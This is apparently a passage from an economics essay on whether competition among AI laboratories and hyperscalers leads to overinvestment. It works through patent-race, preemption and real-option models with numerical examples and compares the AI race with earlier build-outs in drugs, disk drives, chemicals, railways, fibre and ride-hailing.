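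AI spending falls somewhere between the two. A company that builds a data centre pays most of the cost before it knows who will win. A laboratory that rents its computers seems closer to Lee and Wilde's firms, but Anthropic can't cancel most of its large contracts, so a rival's success wouldn't end its payments. Another entrant therefore won't necessarily make the existing firms spend more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, but in its model they only decide how to divide the computers they already have, so racing harder raises the risk of disaster without raising their spending.

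Loury also found that too many firms may enter. Suppose the smallest workable laboratory has a success rate of 0.1 and costs $100 billion. Two laboratories would maximise combined profit, at $467 billion. But entry would stay profitable up to the eighth laboratory, and a ninth would just break even. The ninth would expect to receive $100 billion. Only $11 billion of that comes from having the discovery sooner, and the other $89 billion would otherwise have gone to the eight laboratories already in the race.

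### When society gains from a faster race

Loury concluded that firms spend more than is best for society, but in the model, the winner's prize is society's entire gain. Suppose instead that the discovery is worth S to society, including the benefits to customers and to firms that learn from it, while the winner still gets $1,000 billion. The firms' choices stay the same, but the best choice for society changes.

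| S ($bn) | Total gain, both slow ($bn) | Total gain, one fast ($bn) | Total gain, both fast ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 647 | 610 | 540 |
| 2,000 | 1,313 | 1,360 | 1,340 |
| 3,000 | 1,980 | 2,110 | 2,140 |

Two fast laboratories are better than two slow ones if S exceeds $1,800 billion. They are the best of the three combinations if S exceeds $2,400 billion, meaning the winner keeps less than about 42% of what society gains.

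If S is larger still, the firms may do too little research even as they race. Suppose each could also build a very fast laboratory, with a success rate of 0.3, for $250 billion. Neither would, because against a rival with a fast laboratory it would earn $250 billion, compared with $270 billion if it built a fast one itself. But if S were $10,000 billion, replacing both fast laboratories with very fast ones would make society $331 billion better off. As in the earlier market shared by four firms, the firms therefore invest more than would maximize their joint profit but less than would be best for society.

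If AGI's inventor kept only 2.2% of S, as Nordhaus estimated for the average innovation, a $1,000 billion prize would imply an S of about $45,000 billion, and even the very fast laboratories would probably be too slow. But S can also be smaller than the prize. For example, a firm might release a slightly better model and take $1,000 billion of future profit from the previous leader, while customers gain only $100 billion. S would then be $100 billion, so two slow laboratories would be better than two fast ones, and a single slow one would do about as well as the best that either pair could.

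Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded only that competition in research could push innovation beyond the social optimum. They also found that firms may research too fast while taking too few risks. In AI, every laboratory might spend heavily on the same proven method and neglect unusual ones that could turn out better.

### Business stealing and spillovers

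Business stealing, the profit an innovator takes from its rivals without any matching gain to society, encourages too much research. Research also has spillovers, which are benefits the innovator can't charge for, such as what a rival learns from a new method, and these encourage too little of it. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger, but economists have estimated both for ordinary research and development (R&D).

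Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by looking at which American firms worked on similar technologies and which sold similar products. Research by others working on similar technologies should help a firm, while research by its competitors should hurt it. Firms may also do more research because their whole industry is thriving, so the economists used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research itself.

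They found that spillovers were much larger than business stealing, and that the social returns to R&D were at least twice the private returns. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers about as large as in the mid-1980s. The ratio of social to private returns on additional research seemed to have risen from three to four.

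*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) used a different method and also found that the economy spent too little on research. It used a model of economic growth to calculate the best amount of spending from earlier estimates of the return to research. Even on conservative estimates, the best amount was at least two to four times actual spending.

These results are strong evidence against assuming that competitive research is usually wasteful, but weaker evidence about the race to AGI, because they average over many industries, in most of which firms weren't competing for one enormous prize. AI laboratories work on similar technology and compete closely, so spillovers and business stealing between them could both be unusually large.

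The estimates also concern research, while much of the hyperscalers' capital spending pays for computers that serve customers. Society could need twice as much AI research without needing twice as many data centres. And even if laboratories double their research budgets, they may discover little more than before if they spend the extra money outbidding one another for the same scientists and chips.

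### When does a follower give up?

In the basic model, a firm cannot get ahead through past research. A laboratory that has been working for ten years is no more likely to succeed next year than one that started yesterday with the same success rate. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) therefore studied races in which earlier research improves a firm's chances.

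In the simplest case, research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue until the discovery. Each firm's success rate rises with experience, and neither can learn faster than the other. If firm A starts slightly before firm B, A will be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even if its rival continues too. B would then quit, having wasted its money. B can foresee this, so it quits immediately, even though its chance of making the discovery first might be almost as good as A's.

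Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage of the race, if at all. A race like this causes little overinvestment, because the follower drops out before spending much.

The follower has more reason to stay if it might overtake the leader, for example by getting lucky at an early stage. Suppose a laboratory needs a scientific breakthrough and must then turn it into a product worth $1,000 billion. Looking for the breakthrough costs $40 billion a year, with a success rate of 0.1. Developing the product costs $50 billion a year, with a success rate of 0.2. At 10% interest, reaching the development stage is worth $500 billion to a firm that is alone there, and $300 billion to each of two firms there together.

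At first, both firms look for the breakthrough, since a 10% chance each year of gaining $500 billion is worth $50 billion a year. Either could find it first, however long the other has been looking. Once one firm finds it, the other can gain only the $300 billion. Its yearly chance of doing so is worth $30 billion, which is less than it is spending, so it gives up. If the product were worth $2,000 billion, the same chance would be worth $70 billion a year and the follower would stay in the race. A very large prize can therefore keep a firm going after it has fallen behind.

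A follower can also catch up in secret. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and both firms are four steps from winning it. In each period, a firm can take one step for $5 billion or hurry and take two for $15 billion. A firm without a rival would take one step at a time, spend $20 billion and make a profit of $80 billion. When two firms are level, both hurry, and each spends $30 billion for an even chance at the prize. Their combined expected profit is $40 billion.

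A firm that falls two steps behind in this race quits, and the leader slows down. A firm only one step behind might catch up if it hurries while the leader goes slowly. With these numbers, if the leader has three steps left, a follower with four left quits about nine times in ten and otherwise hurries. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's progress, the smaller the lead that makes the follower quit.

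This example also shows why firms try hardest when they are level. When both have four steps left, each expects a profit of $20 billion. A firm one step ahead would expect about $79 billion, because its rival would probably quit. When one firm is far ahead, another step makes much less difference to either. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found a similar pattern when luck affects progress. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) found that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

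People only partly follow this pattern. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants anonymously in laboratory races and found that they invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. But in an earlier experiment by Zizzo, *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and followers didn't leave the race to the leader as the gap widened. People may stay in races that the models predict they will abandon.

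### Which race does AI resemble?

AI laboratories often overtake one another, so patent-race models in which a small lead decides the race fit them badly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's general capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks.

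Those figures overstate how often the leading laboratory changes, because a laboratory can break its own record. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, four from OpenAI held the record in succession from December 2025 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it in June 2026. OpenAI therefore led for six months, even though no single model held the record for long. Fable 5 also beat the previous record by less than one point, well within the margin of error.

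Still, six months isn't long enough to make a well-funded rival give up. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have also trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found two models within three points of Fable 5 on its index, at roughly a third of the cost per task. One of them, Kimi K3, came from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

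GPT-4's long lead didn't discourage investment either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Part of that increase went to serving customers, and part paid for OpenAI's own computers. But Google, Anthropic and Meta all stayed in the race, and the first two later overtook OpenAI.

They may have stayed partly because a leader's work can help its followers. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) argues that the effect of a lead depends on patents, how easily rivals can copy a product, and how much knowledge spills over. Strong patents can make a follower's research less useful, while easy copying can make it more useful. In AI, a released model at least shows rivals what is possible, and researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them.

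Copying makes joint overinvestment more likely because it keeps firms close together in the race, which is when they spend the most. But it makes social overinvestment less likely, because the gains spread beyond the firm that paid for the research. Very easy copying would also weaken the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and there would be no race.

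Laggards could have other reasons to keep spending. Most patent-race models give the loser nothing, but an AI firm that comes third can still sell its AI models or rent out its computers. If the market has room for several dominant firms, a laggard only has to catch the last of them. Apple, by contrast, is more like the follower that quits at the start of the race.

A laggard may also not know how far behind it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals can see a laboratory's progress only after it releases a model, because firms often use better models privately. This secrecy could let a follower catch up unnoticed, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. It could also let the leader pull far ahead while its rivals keep spending on a race they have already lost.

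The models predict that if a leader's AI improved itself so quickly that nobody could overtake it, and its rivals knew this, the rivals would stop competing for first place and the leader could then slow down. That prediction leaves out the risk of disaster, which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes when it examines how far firms will develop a dangerous technology before stopping. But even without that risk, research spending should be highest while several firms still think they can win, which is also when a firm has the least reason to wait before building its next data centre.

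## Why would a firm build before the demand arrives?

A data centre without customers still costs its owner interest, and its chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. A firm with no rivals would therefore usually wait until customers were ready, but a firm with rivals may lose land, electricity or customers to them if it waits. Investing early to beat a rival is called preemption. It can use up the whole gain from an investment, even when everybody forecasts demand correctly.

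### What waiting is worth

Waiting is valuable when a firm doesn't know how much demand there will be and can't get its money back if there is too little. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, and in a year the firm will learn whether it is worth $180 million or $60 million, with equal probability. Leaving interest aside, building now brings an average profit of $20 million. A firm that waits will build only if the data centre turns out to be worth $180 million, so it makes $80 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $40 million. Economists call this chance to decide later a real option, after the options that investors trade.

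If the firm could sell an unwanted data centre for $90 million, bad news would cost it $10 million instead of $40 million. Building now would then make $35 million on average, and waiting would add only $5 million. Resale protects a firm better against its own failure than against a bad year for AI as a whole, when few other companies would want the building.

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, works out how long a firm without rivals should wait when the value of a research project changes unpredictably. It should invest only once the project's expected value reaches

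cost × β / (β − 1)

If the value has no tendency to grow, then

β = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8r / σ²)]

where r is the interest rate and σ measures how much the value typically moves in a year. At 10% interest, a σ of 10% makes β equal to 5, so the firm should wait until the project is worth 1.25 times its cost. A σ of about 32% makes β equal to 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A firm may therefore be right to turn down a project that would be profitable today.

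A rival makes waiting less valuable. If there is a 30% chance that another firm will take the only suitable site during the year, waiting is worth $28 million in the data centre example, still more than the $20 million from building now. If the chance is above 50%, the firm should build now. The rival can make the same calculation, so each firm has more reason to expect the other to build. In the extreme case that Weeds describes, where the first firm gets everything, waiting is worth nothing and a firm invests as soon as it expects any profit.

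Property developers seem to respond to both uncertainty and competition. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville's *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition* (2006) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the volatility of returns made new investment 13% less likely, about the same effect as a 9% fall in prices. But when a project had more potential competitors nearby, its project-specific risks no longer delayed it.

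### Building earlier and earlier

Preemption doesn't require uncertainty. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million to build, whenever a firm builds it. It will earn nothing until demand arrives in year 10, when it will be worth $200 million. There is room for only one data centre, and interest is 10% a year, compounded continuously. A firm with no rivals builds in year 10 and gains $100 million.

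If two firms want the site and firm A plans to build in year 10, firm B can take it by building slightly earlier. A would then rather build slightly before B, and so on. Each move to an earlier date adds interest to the cost.

| Year of construction | Cost plus interest by year 10 ($m) | Gain in year 10 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 122 | 78 |
| 6 | 149 | 51 |
| 4 | 182 | 18 |
| 3.1 | 200 | 0 |

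The firms stop moving their building dates earlier when the cost plus interest equals $200 million, which is ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9, years before the demand arrives. One of them builds around year 3, and the data centre stands empty for seven years. Its owner gains nothing, customers get the service no sooner, and the $100 million could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. In this case, joint overinvestment is also social overinvestment.

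Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption makes two rivals' profits equal, so being first is worth no more than being second. If the loser could still gain $60 million by using a poorer site, neither firm would build before about year 6.6, when building on the better site would also gain $60 million. Firms again build earlier because of the gap between winning and losing, rather than the size of the prize.

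A firm with an advantage over its rival also keeps some of the gain from waiting. If the site would cost B $120 million, B couldn't break even by building before year 4.9, so A can wait until just before then and keep $33 million. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that profits don't generally become equal when there are more than two firms, so four hyperscalers wouldn't necessarily lose everything they could have gained by waiting.

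### When rivals hold back

Rivals may also both wait. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, both firms can adopt a technology at the late date that suits them best if the gain from preempting is small enough. For example, if launching a service early would bring a firm $5 million before its rival matched it but add $10 million to its costs, neither firm would go first.

Weeds combines this kind of timing with a patent race like Loury's, in which each firm pays for its laboratory once. In the model, either one firm preempts its rival, which invests later, or both firms wait longer than a firm with no rivals would.

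The firms wait because starting research provokes the other firm. Once firm A has a laboratory, it could make the discovery at any moment, so firm B risks losing the patent if it waits for better news about the patent's value. A can foresee that B will respond quickly, and may prefer not to start. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. If the two could agree on a plan, they would open one laboratory first and the other later, and even the first would open sooner than it does when both hold back.

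Such restraint can end suddenly. In a 1996 model of property development by Grenadier, which Weeds discusses, rivals build simultaneously only if demand starts high enough, and even then not necessarily at the best time. Developers who fear losing their last good opportunity may all build at once, even while demand is falling. Firms can also have a stronger motive to preempt rivals when each firm's investment is worth more because others are investing too. Mason and Weeds (2003) found that preemption and this added value together can hasten investment.

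Firms in Weeds's model can prevent a race by holding back. The AI race has already begun, so a hyperscaler that holds back now can't prevent it and may lose its place.

### Spare capacity as a threat

A firm may also build early to deter others from building. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that established firms can keep newcomers out by owning enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle. This strategy works partly because the firms can't undo the investment, so a newcomer knows the capacity will still be there.

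The newcomer must also believe that the established firm would use its spare capacity. Running that capacity lowers the price of everything the firm sells, so a firm that threatens to run it may back down once a rival has arrived. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) analyses how an established firm's earlier decisions shape what a newcomer expects to happen after entering. Maskin's *Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (1999) states that capacity the firm wouldn't want to run after entry has no deterrent effect.

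Suppose, in a version of Maskin's example with larger numbers, that the price of a unit of computing is $300 minus $1 for every unit sold. Each unit costs $100 to build and $100 to run, and a newcomer has to build at least 20 units. If the established firm has 80 units and the newcomer builds 20, the price falls to $200 and the newcomer only breaks even, so it stays out.

The threat is credible because the established firm would still run all 80 units. The last unit brings in $200, costs $100 to run and reduces revenue from the firm's other sales by about $80, so running it leaves the firm about $20 better off. Keeping the newcomer out earns the firm a profit of $1,600, compared with $1,250 if it built 50 units and let the newcomer build 25. With no potential newcomer, it would build 50 units and make $2,500.

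If a unit instead cost $50 to build and $150 to run, the total would be the same, but the established firm would run only 65 of its 80 units after a newcomer entered. The price would be $215 and the newcomer would make money, so the threat would fail. Capacity deters entry best when its owner has already paid most of the cost, as the owner of a finished data centre full of chips probably has.

Uncertain demand makes deterrence more expensive. Suppose costs are the same as in the original example, but the starting price is equally likely to be $240 or $360 instead of a certain $300. When demand is weak, the established firm would run only 60 of its 80 units after entry, so the newcomer would make a profit on average. Keeping the newcomer out now takes 100 units. With 100 units, the established firm would earn only $450 on average, so it would do better to let the newcomer in and earn $1,250.

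Demand for AI is uncertain enough to make this a real obstacle. Deterrence is also a poor explanation for the present boom, because customers are still waiting for capacity and the hyperscalers have little to spare. Even in more settled industries, firms seem to have rarely built spare capacity to deter rivals.

### Claiming land and power

A firm that owns scarce land or a grid connection can delay a rival without threatening to cut prices, because the rival can't use the same site or connection. The rival can still go elsewhere or build its own power station, so owning the land or connection is most valuable where those alternatives are slow.

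BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, describes growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. It also reports that makers of gas turbines for natural gas plants had backlogs of three to five years even before the 2026 conflict in Iran disrupted energy supplies. Those turbines drive compressors, but similar machines generate electricity, so a company that wants its own power station may have to order turbines years ahead.

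Land and grid connections are also fairly cheap to hold, since they last for decades. In the earlier example, a firm would learn after a year whether a $100 million data centre was worth $180 million or $60 million. Suppose it can secure the land and grid connection for $20 million now and decide about the other $80 million later. If the data centre turns out to be worth $180 million, the firm finishes it and makes $80 million. Otherwise, it stops and loses $20 million.

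| What the firm does now | Average profit ($m) |
|---|---|
| Builds everything | 20 |
| Secures the site | 30 |
| Waits, with no rival | 40 |
| Waits, with a 25% chance of losing the site | 30 |
| Waits, with a 50% chance of losing the site | 20 |

Securing the site is always better than building everything, and it is better than waiting if a rival is more than 25% likely to take the site. The firm keeps most of the value of waiting without the risk of being too late. If demand disappoints, the firm may recover some of its $20 million, because other industries also need land and power.

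Securing sites this way can still do harm when many companies do it. Each company might hold several grid connections in case it needs them, while a firm with customers ready to pay can't get one. This makes connections look scarcer than they are, which gives everyone a reason to claim the next one sooner.

### Why early chips are mostly wasted

Chips are much worse to own before the demand arrives. Suppose a firm completes a $100 million data centre three years too early. The building cost $35 million and the equipment cost $65 million, with a useful life of six years, roughly as in Alphabet's accounts.

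At 10% interest, putting up the building early costs an extra $12 million, but the building may be usable for decades. By the time customers arrive, the equipment has cost $88 million with interest and has three useful years left. A firm that waited would pay $65 million for equipment with six useful years left. Early equipment therefore costs about $29 million per useful year, compared with $11 million for equipment bought on time, and the later chips would probably also do more computing for the same money.

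Preemption also gives a firm less reason to buy chips early than to secure sites early. A rival that takes a site keeps it for decades, but if it buys this year's chips, others can still buy next year's, as long as the factories can keep up. A firm worried only about being shut out would secure the land and power, perhaps put up the building, and leave it empty until it had customers.

A firm that believes whoever reaches AGI first will take most of the value might fill its data centers with chips before customers need them. It would use the chips to run experiments, so they could be worth buying even if they never served a customer. Buying chips well ahead of demand is therefore better evidence of winner-take-all expectations than buying land early. Clear cases are hard to find at present, because customers, including the AI laboratories, are waiting for most of the capacity that hyperscalers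 install.

### How shortages make firms order too much

When chip factories can't keep up with demand, a firm that needs chips in three years may have to reserve them now. By reserving chips instead of stockpiling them, the firm avoids owning chips that go out of date in a warehouse, but it commits itself before it knows how many it will need. The BIS warns that temporary shortages "may also amplify over-investment" because firms sign long contracts to secure capacity and are then more exposed if demand falls short.

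Suppose four firms each need 90 sets of chips, but the factory can make only 240 and divides them in proportion to orders. If each firm orders 90, each gets 60. A firm that wants a larger share than its rivals has to order more than they do, so perhaps all four order 135. Each still gets 60, but the factory now has orders for 540 sets. If it expands to meet them, each firm will eventually receive 45 more than it needs.

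If the firms can then cancel their contracts, the factory's owner bears the loss. If they can't, they have to pay for the extra chips, and some will probably install them and cut prices to find customers. Anthropic mostly can't cancel, but some data centre leases have exit clauses, which restore part of the tenant's option to wait.

Relying on short contracts is risky too, as Anthropic found when it ran short of compute. Long contracts also give suppliers confidence to build new factories, which eases the shortage for everyone. But long contracts lead to overinvestment when firms order more than they expect to use, or when all of them rely on the same overoptimistic forecast.

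### Tan's model of the race to AGI

Preemption may also affect when someone releases AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two equal states, with the United States and China in mind. Either can deploy AGI at a cost of I. The longer they spend on safety research, the higher the chance, π, that it will be safe. Safe AGI is worth V, and Tan expects the follower's share of that value, S, to be close to zero. Unsafe AGI causes a disaster in which each state suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it.

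leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that doesn't depend on D.

Suppose I is 100, π is 80%, S is zero and D is 1,000. Leading is better than following if V is above 125, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above 375. If V is 250, the leader expects to lose 100 and the follower 200, so each state would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper threshold rises to 625 and the lower one stays at 125. Tan concludes that a worse disaster doesn't deter the race but only widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

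This conclusion depends on comparing leading with following. If neither state deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 100. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would do the same, and a larger D would give it more reason to. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the risk of disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan explains that the states in that model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Tan's result is best read as describing what happens once neither side believes the other will stop.

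Tan also doesn't work out the value of waiting, leaving that to future research. V moves unpredictably in the model, but Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. Unlike Weeds's formula for a firm, they don't show how long uncertainty should make a state wait.

Companies differ from Tan's states in ways that weaken the result. The runner-up in a commercial race can probably still sell its models, and if it kept a quarter of the value, the lower threshold would double from 125 to 250. The cost of deploying, I, also falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel out as the shared disaster does, and doubling I would double the threshold too. So even in this model, the prospect of losing its own money would slow down a company that ignored a disaster it would share with its rival.

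## Did firms in earlier races overinvest?

Contest and patent-race models can predict a ruinous race or almost no race, depending on the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, how easily followers can catch up and how much firms can observe about each other. Economists who studied individual research programmes and factories found less racing than the simplest models predict. The large build-outs of railways, fibre and ride-hailing cost investors far more, but rivalry was only one reason.

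### Drug research

Textbooks often use drug companies chasing the same patent as their example of a winner-take-all race. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether drug companies behave that way, using more than 17 years of confidential spending records for individual research programmes from ten large American and European firms.

If the firms were racing, we would expect each to have spent more on a programme when its rivals did. We would also expect each to have discovered less when its rivals discovered more, because every discovery by one firm would leave fewer for the rest.

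Neither happened. Spending on similar programmes was only weakly correlated across firms, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for scientific advances that would have attracted every firm. Changes in spending weren't correlated at all. In a later talk, published as a chapter of OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), Cockburn said that a firm's spending in one year depended almost entirely on its spending the year before. Measured by important patents per research dollar, a firm whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. Rivals' discoveries seem to have helped the firm more than they hindered it.

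The spending result is weaker evidence than it looks, because rivals can overspend without visibly reacting to each other. In Tullock's raffle for $1,000 billion, two equal firms spend $250 billion each. If one raises its spending to $300 billion, the other's best response is to cut its own by about $2 billion. Their budgets would show almost no correlation, even though together the firms spend about half the value of the prize. Cockburn acknowledged that a follower giving up would also weaken the correlation.

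Cockburn and Henderson concluded only that the more extreme forms of rent dissipation probably describe the drug industry poorly. They had no measure of what society gains from new drugs, so they couldn't say whether the industry does too much research or too little. Their data also covered drug discovery but not the clinical trials that follow. Four drug companies helped fund the work.

Duplication in this industry also has benefits. After Squibb patented captopril, a blood-pressure drug, in 1977, rivals brought out at least 11 more of the same type. Patients respond differently to each, so it helps that doctors can try several. Competition also seems to have lowered prices. OHE reports that in 19 classes of drug sold in Britain, two of the 21 follower drugs launched between 1969 and 1979 were priced at or below the market leader, compared with 26 of the 37 launched between 1990 and 1998.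 Lower prices reduce the firms' combined profit but save money for whoever pays for the medicine.

### Disk drives

Computer disk drive makers behaved more like racers. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader, even after allowing for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance. The pattern was weaker where there were many entrants or where firms made drives for their own computers, as one would expect if rivalry was the cause.

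A leader may hold back because a new product replaces its own sales. Suppose a better disk drive would earn $100 million. A leader earning $60 million from the old drive gains $40 million by launching the new one, while a follower earning $10 million gains $90 million. Igami estimated this effect using data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to preempt newcomers and much lower costs, yet they innovated later. Reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51% of the delay.

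These results support the idea that firms race, but not the prediction that a follower gives up as soon as it falls behind. They also suggest that the race did society little harm. Igami simulated broad patents and trade barriers, and found that they could hardly improve on what the industry achieved without them.

Google may have faced the same problem in 2022. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, five years earlier. But a good chatbot threatened Google's search business, while OpenAI had no search business to protect.

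### Chemical plants

The evidence is weaker for the theory that firms build spare capacity to keep rivals out. Lieberman (1987) examined 38 chemical products in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* and found that established producers rarely built ahead of demand to deter newcomers, and generally invested much as the newcomers did.

One exception was DuPont, which in the early 1970s had about 40% of the North American market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It began building a plant of twice the normal size to discourage its rivals from expanding. But *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries* (Gilbert and Lieberman, 1987) found that, across 24 chemical products, one firm's investment made its rivals less likely to expand for a while but didn't bring a lasting gain in market share. Investing first mainly helped firms take turns, so that they avoided building too much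 at once.

*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) found that in markets with few producers, established firms did invest faster once a newcomer had arrived, but cut back to make room for each other's expansion. Today's hyperscalers are all expanding together and competing to supply OpenAI. If they saw each other as the established firms and OpenAI as the newcomer, they might instead expand in response to OpenAI and cut back in response to one another.

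Chemical producers sold well-understood products, and nobody expected one of them to end up with the whole market. Booms in which people expected a new technology to transform the economy are a closer match for AI but harder to interpret. Firms might overbuild to beat their rivals, because everyone overestimates demand, or because investors supply money too cheaply. These explanations differ in when spending should stop. Firms competing for dominance should keep spending even when they know how large the market is, while firms that misjudged demand should stop when they learn its actual level, and firms relying on cheap finance should stop when it runs out.

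### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's first long-distance railways, built mostly in the 1830s, paid good dividends, and by 1845 hundreds of companies wanted to build more. Parliament passed more than 260 acts authorising new lines in 1846. Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income.

Railway companies expected to dominate, but only in their own regions. A company with a line in a district could expect to keep most of the district's traffic unless Parliament authorised a second line. Established companies therefore proposed branches and extensions partly to keep rivals out, and newcomers hurried to submit plans before others claimed their routes. Promoters had to deposit plans by 30 November 1845 for consideration in the next parliamentary session, which left little time to check whether a line would be profitable.

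The result was a good deal of duplication, with competing companies building several routes between places that one could have served. The historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network that could have provided the service Britain had in 1914 with about 13,000 miles of track instead of 20,000. But not all of the extra 7,000 miles dates from the 1840s, and Casson designed his network knowing where the towns and traffic would be.

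Investors did badly, with railway shares losing about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Many buyers had hoped for dividends of around 10%, but by 1850 the average was below 3%. The railways stayed in use, however, and passengers and shippers gained a lot from them. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that moving the traffic of 1865 without railways would have cost up to about a tenth of the national income of England and Wales, though his estimate covers the whole network, including the profitable early lines.

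Rivalry helps to explain why railway companies built parallel lines, but not why the public paid for them. Most of the money came from people who expected the new lines to earn as much as the first ones, which had connected the largest cities. Low interest rates and payment by installment increased the overinvestment. An investor could often buy a share by paying a tenth of its price or less, but had to pay the rest when the company called for it. Construction therefore peaked two years after share prices did. Long-term contracts for chips and computing could similarly keep AI spending high after companies had changed their minds.

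### American fibre, 1996 to 2001

After a 1996 law opened American telecommunications to more competition, several new companies built national networks alongside those of AT&T, MCI and Sprint. According to Goswami, telecoms companies laid about 80 million miles of optical fibre at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The figure counts every strand in a cable separately. At the peak, between 85% and 95% of the fibre was "dark", meaning installed but unused.

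The builders relied on a false account of how fast the internet was growing. WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and a US government report repeated the figure in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. Traffic had briefly grown that fast around 1995, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated in 1998 that it was roughly doubling each year, which would multiply it eightfold in three years.

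Dark fibre is a poor measure of the waste, though, because digging accounts for most of a route's cost. Suppose a trench costs $60 million and each bundle of fibre laid in it costs $5 million. A company that needs one bundle but lays four spends $80 million instead of $65 million. Three-quarters of its fibre is dark, but the unused bundles account for less than a fifth of its spending, and the company avoids digging again if traffic grows. The costlier duplication came from companies digging separate trenches between the same cities. Better equipment also let each strand carry far more traffic, so even the lit strands could have served many more customers.

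Few of the builders seem to have expected one winner. James Crowe, who ran the newcomer Level 3, argued that new technology would keep cutting the price of bandwidth and that customers would respond by buying much more of it. Several companies could have prospered if his forecast of demand had come true soon enough. Companies can also overbuild when each overestimates its own share of the market. If eight companies correctly forecast the size of a market and each builds enough for a quarter of it, together they build twice what customers need.

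Global Crossing, WorldCom and several smaller companies went bankrupt in 2002, and their shareholders lost nearly everything. Users did well, however, because prices dropped. William Norton estimates that the wholesale price of an internet connection fell by about 90% between 1998 and 2003, and Goswami credits cheap bandwidth with making new data-intensive businesses possible.

The inflated forecasts started the boom, but they can't fully explain why it lasted. Coffman and Odlyzko's lower estimate was public in 1998, but companies kept building for two more years. They slowed down when investors stopped buying their shares and bonds. Cheap finance therefore probably contributed as much to the boom as the mistaken forecasts did, while the hope of dominating the market contributed relatively little.

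### Ride-hailing in the 2010s

Ride-hailing is the clearest case of firms spending heavily because they expected a market to have one main winner. Uber and its rivals owned few cars, so they spent much of their money on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. Bill Gurley, an Uber investor and board member, argued in a 2014 essay that more passengers attract more drivers, which shortens waits and attracts still more passengers. By this reasoning, a company that got far enough ahead in a city might become impossible to catch.

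Uber's operating losses from 2016 to 2022 came to about $29 billion, though that total also includes food delivery, research on self-driving cars and a large charge for employees' shares. Lyft, its main American rival, lost roughly another $10 billion before its first annual profit in 2024.

The feedback that Gurley described was real but weaker than investors had hoped. Passengers care a great deal about cutting the average wait from ten minutes to five but hardly at all about cutting it from three to two, so a smaller company could compete once it had enough drivers. Many drivers worked for both companies, and passengers could compare prices on two apps in seconds. A lead in Chicago also did little to help a company compete in Jakarta.

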